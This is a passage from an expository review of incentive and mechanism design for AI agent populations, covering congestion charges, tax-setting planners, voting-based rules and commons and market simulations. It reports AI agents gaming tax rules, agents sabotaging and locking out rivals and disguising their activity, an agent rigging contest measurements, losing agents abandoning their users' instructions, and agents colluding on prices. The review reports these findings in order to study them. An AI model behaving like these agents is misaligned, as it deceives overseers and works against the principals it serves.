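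| **Shared record, one dishonest organisation** | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The dishonest host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints. With the shared record, its approval of its own agents' crimes had no effect because the other two organisations refused them. Its false reports failed because the honest organisation that checked them found no crime in the record.

As Hyland-Wood and colleagues say, these outcomes followed from the design. The researchers had scripted the cheating, and the rules ignored each organisation's verdict on its own agents. The study therefore demonstrates how the protection works but does not measure how often it would succeed.

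The agents' reactions were not scripted. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though the host never upheld one. None of them proposed removing any of the dishonest organisation's agents, although they could have. The designer could not rely on agents to notice a corrupt host and act against it, at least for this model over two simulated days.

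The dishonest organisation never tried the obvious cheat of refusing its competitors' legitimate actions. Every other organisation had to accept an action, so a single organisation could have brought the town to a halt by refusing. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol or the program that carried out accepted actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues plan an outside security audit before they release the protocol.

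### The costs of blocking and recording

A record that everyone can check is bad for privacy. Under CoordX, every party holds a copy of every entry and keeps its copies even if the others later exclude it. Identity binding creates a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. One alternative is to trace an agent only after something goes wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way for an agent's vendor to do this without registering every agent or constantly exposing owners' identities.

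Blocking rules can also stop useful actions. Suppose a marketplace blocks every payment above $1,000 to a new supplier. Of 100 such payments, 2 are frauds that would lose $5,000 each, and 98 are honest purchases worth $200 each to the buyers. The rule prevents $10,000 in fraud losses but costs buyers $19,600. Paying a person $20 to review each payment would cost $2,000, and if the reviewer could spot the frauds, it would prevent the same losses without blocking the honest purchases. Hu and Rong recommend light checks for searches and drafts, with stronger proof, larger deposits and human approval as the possible harm grows.

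Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure this drawback. Their rule removed only four tools, and using any of them was a crime by definition. They cite CaMeL, a system that restricts a single agent's actions to protect it from malicious instructions. An agent solved 77% of a set of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

Some harms look exactly like permitted actions. The agents in the town could still use ordinary messages to insult and mislead one another or to conspire against a third. The experiment did not count such harms, but they can be serious, as with the attackers' private messages in Ng and Shen's market. Designers have to deal with them through model training, monitoring and later penalties.

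Somebody also has to be able to change the rules. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ERC-8004. None had a procedure for voting or for referring a group's decision to a person. A2A permits extensions that could add these procedures, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed such an extension.

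A shared record does not settle who should be able to change the rules. If three organisations must all agree to a change, any one of them can stop the others from fixing a bad rule. If only two must agree, they can pass a rule that blocks the third's products and enforce it through the record.

Delay makes a protocol harder to change, because nobody wants to leave one that everyone else uses. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks but cannot verify the routes they announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it offline worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that can verify routes. A marketplace for agents should therefore decide how to amend its rules before much trade depends on them.

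## Adjusting incentives while the population learns

Some rules have to change far more often than any amendment procedure allows. For example, a charge for computing time may need to rise within minutes when demand rises. The designer can set a fixed formula for adjusting the charge, so that the charge can change without an amendment. This creates a control loop, and whether the charge settles depends on how fast it changes and how the agents respond.

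### A charge on a shared server

Suppose many agents each send a job to one of two servers. The private server always has a delay of 1. The shared server's delay equals *x*, the share of agents using it, so the delay is 0.6 when 60% of agents use it. The shared server is never slower than the private one, so without a charge every agent uses it and waits 1.

The average delay is

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 3/4 + (*x* − 1/2)²

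The average wait is lowest, at 3/4, when half the agents use each server. Those on the shared server then wait 1/2, and those on the private one wait 1. Agents don't reach this split by themselves because each considers its own delay and ignores how much it slows the others.

The designer can charge agents *p* to use the shared server, in units where a charge of 1 is as bad as a delay of 1. Agents switch until delay plus charge is the same on both servers, which happens when *x* + *p* = 1. A charge of 1/2 therefore produces the best split. Delay plus charge is still 1 for every agent, so the agents gain only if the designer returns the money. The charge raises an average of 1/4 per agent, and refunding that amount to every agent lowers each agent's total to 3/4.

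A designer who knew all this would set the charge at 1/2 immediately. Suppose it knows only that half the agents should use each server, and changes the charge every round by *k* times the gap:

new *p* = *p* + *k*(*x* − 1/2)

Since *x* = 1 − *p*, raising the charge lowers the share by the same amount. The next gap is therefore (*x* − 1/2) − *k*(*x* − 1/2), or 1 − *k* times the old one. The table shows the percentage of agents on the shared server, starting from 60%.

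| *k* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.3 | settles gradually |
| **1** | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | settles in one step |
| **1.5** | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 48.8 | overshoots, then settles |
| **2** | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | never settles |
| **2.5** | 60 | 35 | 72.5 | 16.3 | swings grow |

The loop converges if *k* is between 0 and 2 and diverges if *k* is above 2. It oscillates if *k* is above 1. When *k* is 2.5, the share reaches 100% in round 5, and after that all the agents change servers together every round. The average delay is then 1, the same as without a charge.

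### Late measurements and agents that plan ahead

If usage figures arrive one round late, the designer corrects an error that may no longer exist. The next error equals the current one minus *k* times the previous one. With *k* at 1, which was ideal before, the share goes 60%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 40%, 50% and then repeats. The loop converges only if *k* is below 1. The same happens if the figures are prompt but agents choose servers according to the previous round's charge.

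If the formula and the usage figures are public, agents can remove this second kind of delay by calculating the coming charge instead of relying on the old one. The designer could even announce that each round's charge will equal the share of agents using the server in that round. Using the shared server then costs 2*x* in total, and if agents can predict one another, half of them will use it right away. Kydland and Prescott recommended this kind of fixed rule.

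But anticipation can also make a stable loop unstable. When the charge is high and agents expect it to fall, those whose jobs can wait will postpone them. Suppose a rise of 0.1 in the charge now drives away 20% of the agents instead of 10%. The error is then multiplied by 1 − 2*k* each round, so a *k* of 1.5, which used to shrink the error, now doubles it. A designer who doesn't know how strongly agents will respond should start with a small *k*.

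### Charging for harm instead of aiming at a fixed share

The target can become wrong. Suppose engineers double the shared server's capacity, so that its delay is *x*/2. The average delay is now lowest, at 0.5, when everyone uses that server. A designer still aiming for an even split would raise the charge to 0.75, and the average delay would be 0.625.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proposes moving the charge part of the way each round towards the current externality, the cost that one more user imposes on the others. On the original server this cost is *x*, so the charge *p* settles at 1/2, where *p* = *x*. After the upgrade the cost is *x*/2. At a charge of 1/2 everyone moves to the shared server, which makes the externality 1/2 again, so the charge doesn't change. The designer needs to know how delay rises with use, but not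 the best split.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if such a charge stops changing, the agents are at the social optimum, whatever method they use to learn. Their proof that the charge does stop changing also requires that each charge lead to a single equilibrium and that charges change much more slowly than the agents' choices. For road networks with tolls, which work like the two servers, they prove convergence only from tolls that are already close to the right ones.

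A designer could instead make small changes to the charge and keep those that reduce the average delay, but this method can get stuck. If the charge starts at 1.2, nobody uses the shared server, so small changes to the charge don't affect the delay. The rule of Maheshwari and colleagues would still lower the charge, because the externality of an empty server is zero.

### Steering agents with small payments

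In some games the best outcome is already an equilibrium, but the agents are stuck in a worse one. Suppose two agents each choose between an old data format and a new one. The old format earns an agent 1/2 whatever the other does. The new format earns each agent 1 if both use it, but an agent that uses it alone gets 0. If both start with the old format, neither gains by switching alone.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, give a mediator the power to pay agents. They assume only that the agents are "no-regret" learners, meaning that in the long run each does about as well on average as if it had always played its best single action. The mediator pays a small bonus for using the new format, plus 1 if the other agent doesn't use it. With a bonus of 0.05, the payoffs are:

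| | Other agent uses new format | Other agent uses old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses new format** | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| **Agent uses old format** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The new format is now better in both columns, so both agents learn to use it. Once they do, the mediator no longer owes compensation and pays only the bonus. As the period lengthens, the mediator can offer a smaller bonus, and its average payment tends to zero. Novikov describes the same technique in the Moscow tradition, where a principal offers arbitrarily small bonuses so that it no longer has to rely on indifferent agents choosing the outcome it prefers.

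The guarantee is slow to take effect. If an agent's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reducing the guaranteed limit on the average payment to a tenth of its value takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, two such agents would need about 10 million rounds for the limit to fall to 0.1. They did not try to make the formula tight, so real agents may learn much faster.

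The total budget also has to keep growing. For any fixed budget, Zhang and colleagues construct no-regret agents that exhaust it and still play the worse equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds. Games with several moves are harder still, because the mediator may see only the moves that agents actually make. It may then have to compensate agents in situations that rarely arise, and rarer situations require larger payments, so no fixed cap on payments works for every such game. If the target requires agents to choose at random, the mediator may also have to send them advice.

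Small payments are enough here because both agents want to stay with the new format once they reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to keep paying each cooperator at least 1 per round forever.

Later work assumes that the designer knows or controls less. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a designer can steer a very large population to a chosen behaviour without knowing how the environment reacts to the agents' actions. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies whether an ordinary player can steer others through its own moves, without paying anyone. This matters in a marketplace, where any trader might try to steer the others this way.

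### Designers that learn by trial and error

In two-level learning, the designer learns which rules to set while the agents learn to respond to them. Both usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Each agent's reward is its own payoff, while the designer's reward measures how well the whole group does.

Such a designer can find strategies that change as the population changes. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that learned to influence players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At first it rewarded cooperation. As more players cooperated and it had to give out more rewards, it switched to punishing defection.

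Adjusting incentives is difficult because the designer and the agents each learn from a situation the other keeps changing. Suppose the designer introduces the charge of 1/2 when everyone is on the shared server, and the agents close a tenth of the remaining gap to the new split each round. After one round the average delay is still 0.95, so a designer who judged the charge at that point would think it almost useless. After 20 rounds the delay is 0.754.

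### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, used two-level learning to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for income, with more skilled agents earning more per house. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner set the rate for each income bracket. The planner could observe the agents' trades but not their skills. The simulation divided the tax revenue equally among the agents.

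To keep learning stable, the researchers let the agents practise for about 30 million steps before the planner began to optimise. They gradually introduced a penalty for working, then taxes, which they set largely at random so that agents learned to respond to many tax schedules. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve, partly because agents that had not yet learned to work well gave it misleading results.

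The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly income responds to tax. In a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same taxes. In the trading economy with four agents, it scored more than 8% higher than the formula on a welfare measure that favours poorer agents, and more than 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

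The planner's advantage came largely from effects that the formula leaves out. When the rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The poorer agents who sold them then earned less too, although their own incomes were far below that bracket. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used this higher value in their comparison, and the planner still outperformed the formula.

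The agents also learned to game the taxes, though the planner still achieved its gains. Some of the rates it learned were lower on high incomes than on middle incomes, which rewards agents for earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first year and none in the second pays 50. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

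The results are hard to carry over to real economies. The agents could shift income between years but could not hide it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the planner's lead depends on the welfare measure and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids by design a classic objection to policy forecasts, that past data don't show how people will respond to a new policy. It does so for the simulated agents, which adapt to each new tax, but real people may adapt differently.

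The schedules also differed greatly between versions of the economy, and Zheng and colleagues could not explain them intuitively. They say their conclusions are not meant for the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up on pandemic policy, also does not endorse using its results in actual policymaking.

### A redistribution rule that people voted for

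*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trained a designer to win votes from real people. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players.

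Three existing rules served as competitors. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of its 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of its 2. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

| | Basis for payment | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| **Libertarian** | coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
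| **Liberal egalitarian** | fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, and real players in that position tended to contribute less.

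Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. The designer then learned by trial and error which rule would win the most votes from these simulated players. Next, new groups of people played under both the learned rule and a competing rule, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

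| Competitor | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | 66.2% |
| **Libertarian** | 60.8% |
| **Liberal egalitarian** | 54.5% |
| **Rule trained on perfectly rational players** | 57.2% |
| **Human referees** | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The human referees rewarded poor players too little for generous contributions, despite having about an hour of training and earning £2 for each vote they won.

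The contest with the rule trained on rational players shows how much a designer depends on its model of the population. That rule paid mainly the three poor players, who formed a majority. With real players, the rich one soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four players started with the same amount, the two learned rules did equally well.

The learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule only narrowly, and when inequality was greatest it received 47.4% of the vote, too close to 50% to show which rule players preferred. Koster and colleagues accept that a designer that seeks votes could sacrifice a minority, and suggest adding protections to its objective. The players learned each rule by experience and did not know whether a person or a program had designed it, so the votes don't show that people would accept an AI designer. Koster and colleagues reject "AI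 government" and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt any policy.

A 2025 follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, applied the approach to a shared resource that players could exhaust. With new groups of people, the learned rule produced higher returns, more equality and wider participation than the fixed rules it was compared with. Unlike them, it shared more equally when the resource was abundant.

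### Language models that set taxes

Language models can act as both the planner and the agents. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with earning power drawn from US census data and personalities described in ordinary language, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. Each worker chose how many hours to work. Once every "tax year", a planner could change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. The workers and the planner all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now old. The researchers used prompts to give each of them a record of what it had tried and how well that had worked, and did not retrain the model.

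The experiment directly tests how quickly a designer should act. The table shows how close the planner came to the best possible welfare.

| Steps in a tax year | Steps in the whole run | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 310 | 62.3% |
| **16** | 600 | 64.9% |
| **64** | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| **128** | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| **256** | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Runs with longer tax years were also longer overall, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because the planner had fewer chances to change the taxes in those runs (about 23 in the last row, compared with 39 in the first). Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule, and years longer than that brought no further benefit. The planner also needed clear instructions about when to stop experimenting. Without the instruction to return to schedules that had worked, welfare fell from 84.9% to 63.0% of the best possible.

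The planner raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule. In that test, a worker that judged itself dissatisfied with its taxes lost a large part of its measured welfare, so some of the gain came from changing the language model's judgments rather than anyone's income or hours. *LLM Economist* also claims in its abstract to improve on Saez's approach, but a schedule based on that approach did better in both of the detailed comparisons. However, those schedules had an advantage because the search for them began from the language model's own solution.

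*TaxAgent* (2025) also used a language model to design taxes and found that the model's taxes increased equality without greatly reducing productivity. The main advance over the AI Economist is convenience, because a designer can describe workers and goals in words and the model can begin without millions of steps of training. The model can also give reasons for its choices, although in Zhu and colleagues' auction experiments, models often changed their stated reasoning without changing their bids.

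Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner each year. With three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and each new one reset the taxes. Welfare sometimes jumped when a planner with a good tax schedule won, then drifted when a planner with a poor one took over. Longer terms would give workers more time to adapt to each schedule and more evidence to judge it by. The excluded worker in the three-worker case would still need a protection that the other two could not vote away.

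## Testing the rules on simulated and real populations

A rule that works in one simulated economy may fail when the agents run on different models, when more agents join, or when some try to exploit it. A designer can look for these failures before anyone has money at stake by simulating the same population many times and changing one condition at a time.

### A test procedure

Suppose the designer wants to limit each agent fishing a shared lake to 10 tonnes a month and fine any agent that takes more.

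| Step | What to run | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | the lake with no limit | whether there is a problem to solve |
| **Rule** | the limit and the fine | how much changes in total |
| **Prompt-only control** | the same limit in the agents' instructions, with no fine | how much of the change comes from the wording |
| **Mixed models** | agents from several vendors | whether the rule works only among copies of one model |
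| **Hostile participants** | some agents with orders to evade or abuse the rule | how much damage a few can do |
| **Growing numbers** | 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents | whether a small test predicts a large market |
| **Repeated runs** | every condition at least ten times | how much results vary by chance |
| **Separate outcomes** | fish left in the lake, income and hunger, as well as reported catches | whether agents satisfy the rule without producing the benefit |

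Results are hard to interpret without these steps. The Cournot experiment scored firms partly on the same measures that triggered its penalties, and Ng and Shen ran each condition of their 18-agent marketplace only once.

### Why a run counts as one result

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran ten simulations per condition, each with four agents sharing an energy reserve for 24 rounds. That makes 960 turns per condition but only ten independent results. If the agents empty the reserve in round 15, all four face an empty reserve in round 16, so their later decisions mostly reflect that same event.

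Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each run contains *m* decisions and *r* is the correlation between decisions in the same run, *N* decisions carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Here *m* is 96. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 960 decisions are worth about 91, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 20.

Ten runs per condition can be enough to detect a large effect. In each model family, each of the ten runs with a scarce reserve ended with a larger deficit than any of the ten runs in which supply matched demand. If scarcity made no difference, the chance of this result in a given family would be 1 in 184,756.

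More runs of the same model show how reliably that model behaves, but they provide little evidence about other models. A designer who wants to know whether a rule will work for models not yet admitted should count each model, or each combination of models, as one result.

### Commons experiments since GovSim

GovSim was the first widely used test of this kind. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five copies of a model a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the agents left doubled each month, up to that limit, so each could take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. They chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. Across the lake, pasture and pollution games, GPT-4o did best, lasting 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* later reproduced most of the results.

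When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to an established group, the number of runs in which the group survived fell to 5 of 15. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large nearly half the time, so the result is weak evidence that one hostile agent can ruin a group.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), when agents chose their catch, the prompt stated how much each could take before the resource began to shrink if everyone took that amount. Groups with this prompt lasted significantly longer. Piatti and colleagues present it as a form of moral reasoning, but it also gave agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate. If a catch limit succeeds, a designer should therefore check whether merely announcing the number works as well.

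In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write the rules. They drafted laws as short programs, tested them on a copy of the lake and voted on them. Eight models each played five runs per condition, for a total of 40 runs in each. When the lake could feed everyone, lawmaking raised the number of runs that lasted to the end without starvation from 21 to 30. That difference would be fairly convincing alone, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and after correction for that, chance would produce a difference this large about 21% of the time. When the lake could not feed all five agents, lawmaking raised the number only from 0 to 1.

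Two additions to the scarce lake each raised the number of successful communities to 11 of 40. One gave the community a stock of 100 units to share out, and the other let the agents reason at length. Ten of the eleven successful communities with the stock kept all five members, while all eleven with longer reasoning had expelled at least one. Rehm's main measure counted starvation as failure but not expulsion, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have rated the two additions equally.

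### Scarcity without a rule

In the energy experiment, each agent needed 10 kWh a night and could supply 7.25 kWh itself, so the four agents together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. Only the refill speed varied. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, adjusted for wear.

| Most the reserve could refill in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
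|---|---|---|---|
| **13.75 kWh** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **11.00 kWh** | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| **10.00 kWh** | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| **9.17 kWh** | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The first row is a useful addition to any baseline because it rules out the possibility that the instructions themselves make agents drain the reserve. In the last row, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, although the shortfall was only 1.83 kWh a round, less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal planners would do with the same choices. Even selfish planners would have kept the reserve healthy if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, so the depletion was avoidable without any change in the agents' goals.

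Longer reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall in the last row to 10.2% but did not significantly change the other models' shortfalls. The agents could not talk and the experiment did not test any rules, so a designer could use it as a baseline for testing a fee or a cap.

### From four agents to hundreds

Simulating a large population is expensive if a language model makes every decision. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by asking each model for a strategy once, first in words and then as code, and using the code to play. For half the strategies, the prompt asked the model to put the agent's own interests first, and for the other half, the group's.

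They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and who tended to copy users with higher earnings. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

| | Users who chose the group's interests, groups of 4 | Same, groups of 64 | Welfare achieved, groups of 4 | Same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributing to a shared fund** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
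| **Preventing a disaster together** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

A designer who tested only groups of four would have been far too optimistic about larger groups. But the return on each contribution also fell as groups grew. The shared fund doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so an agent that put in 1 got back 0.50 of its own contribution in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. A test of group size alone would have to hold that return fixed. For simplicity, Willis and colleagues also used strategies that could not talk to or recognise one another. Real markets may offer more ways to sustain cooperation.

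### Bank runs and other financial failures

A sound bank can fail if too many depositors withdraw at once, because it must then sell assets at a discount. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated three games: such a bank with 15 depositors, a borrower whose eight creditors could demand early repayment, and a crowdfunded project that needed 14 of 15 investors. Seven models played each game five times, with copies of the same model in every role.

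Without a mechanism, agents saw only their own position and the state of the bank, borrower or project one round late. The three mechanisms let them make promises that the software enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder paid for promises; in the second, it asked for promises without paying; and in the third, the participants formed their own coalition. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 35.

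| | Bank | Borrower | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| **Paid promises** | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| **Unpaid promises** | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| **Coalition** | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Paying for promises worked less well for the bank and the borrower, partly because the promised payments added to their debts. Early commitment seemed to matter. Runs in which more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. This is only a correlation, and groups that were already confident may have committed sooner.

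The evidence for the coalition's effect also looks stronger when counted by runs than by models. The increase from 8 to 26 runs in which the bank was saved looks overwhelming. But there were only seven models, of which five improved and two stayed the same. If the coalition had no effect, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time. The two GPT models saved the bank in only 1 of 10 runs even with a coalition, so an operator whose market ran on them could not rely on the average.

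The experiment also lacked a control in which agents could share reliable information but make no binding promises, so either the information or the enforcement could explain the gains. The baseline failure rates do not predict how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the finances near the point where the outcome depends on coordination. However, the mechanisms kept most of their advantage when the researchers made conditions easier or harder.

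### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the agents, unlike those in these games, did not know that others were taking part. Three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

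The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own activity and in many runs locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these runs one agent had first locked the others out. In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

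In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents set up a contest instead. They agreed to measure how well each version of the program performed and give the codebase to the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers stopped following their own users' instructions.

The agents had in effect designed a mechanism, a contest that ended the fighting. But no user had agreed to it, and one participant had helped choose the measurements that decided the result. A designer who recorded only whether the conflict ended would count the contest as a success. The designer should also record whether each principal authorised it, and could supply a procedure for such disputes in advance.

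Another experiment put three to eight agents in a market where each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical sellers in full competition would also charge identical prices. Matching prices show collusion only if they stay well above cost, so a test should record the sellers' margins as well as whether their prices match.

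Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. In one run, agents that shared a limited job queue sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. Tests on copies of one model may therefore show some failures that a mixed population would avoid, so an operator that expects agents from several vendors should test them together.

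A rule that makes agents more suspicious might protect them from liars but also lead them to dismiss honest agents. Anthropic gave an agent four informants, one of which sometimes lied, and newer models were better at discounting the liar. In a second test, groups of four had to choose between two options when the decisive facts were known only to individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Hostile participants are therefore best tested alongside honest agents who have unwelcome information.

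### A market among 69 people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) details the employee market that Baronchelli describes. Claude first interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, bargained and closed deals without consulting them. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants brought in the goods.

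Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Because the same items appeared in every copy, the researchers could compare prices for the same item. On average, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so these differences are about 13% and 12%. The broken bicycle that sold for $27 more with the stronger model was an extreme case. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

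Nobody lost money this way, since the real market was one of the two in which everyone had Opus. But the participants did not know that when they rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. An operator therefore cannot rely on complaints to reveal unequal representation and has to compare prices, ideally by assigning models at random as Anthropic did.

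Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for people's asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and nobody tried to cheat them, so the market shows how agents behave under friendly conditions.

### Wording and model generations

Instructions can matter much more than they did in that market. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and described the same strategic character to them in different formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

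The change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents and by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, so testing it alone would have understated the effect. DeepSeek's cooperation shifted less against a copy of itself than against the scripted opponents.

Suppose a rule brought GPT-5.2's cooperation to 95% in every format. It would appear to lower cooperation by 3 points with the paragraph, where it was already 98%, and to raise it by 72 points with the list. The baseline, the rule and the prompt-only control therefore all need to be tested with several wordings. The same researchers argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that claims about policies need the most thorough checks of this kind, because people may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

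Agents' votes are just as sensitive to changes in the ballot or prompt. In Rehm's experiments, a law to expel a member received 8% approval when the ballot showed who would go immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on which single sentence was added to the prompt. The result of a vote among agents may therefore depend more on the ballot than on what their principals would want.

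Switching to a new generation of models can change results as much as changing the prompt. When swarms of agents built a game together, Anthropic found that the choice of model made a large difference, while assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little. The oldest models made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflict mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined their work successfully.

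Testing every combination takes many runs. Four models, three group sizes, three wordings and four conditions make 144 combinations, or 1,440 runs at ten per combination. A designer could first test the baseline, the rule and the prompt-only control on every model, then use the remaining runs on the changes that affect the result most.

### How the simulated market shapes the result

The rules of a simulation can affect its results as much as the agents do. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 for an item, and four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain, from the three best trades, is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Chupilkin varied the trading rules but kept the agents and their payoffs the same. The table shows the share of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

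| | All four models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central matching of sealed bids** | 88.6% | 100.0% | 63.8% |
| **Open offers that anyone can accept** | 71.5% | 35.2% | 81.4% |
| **Sellers post prices** | 66.5% | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| **Buyers post prices** | 66.2% | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| **Bargaining in random pairs** | 56.4% | 81.0% | 33.2% |

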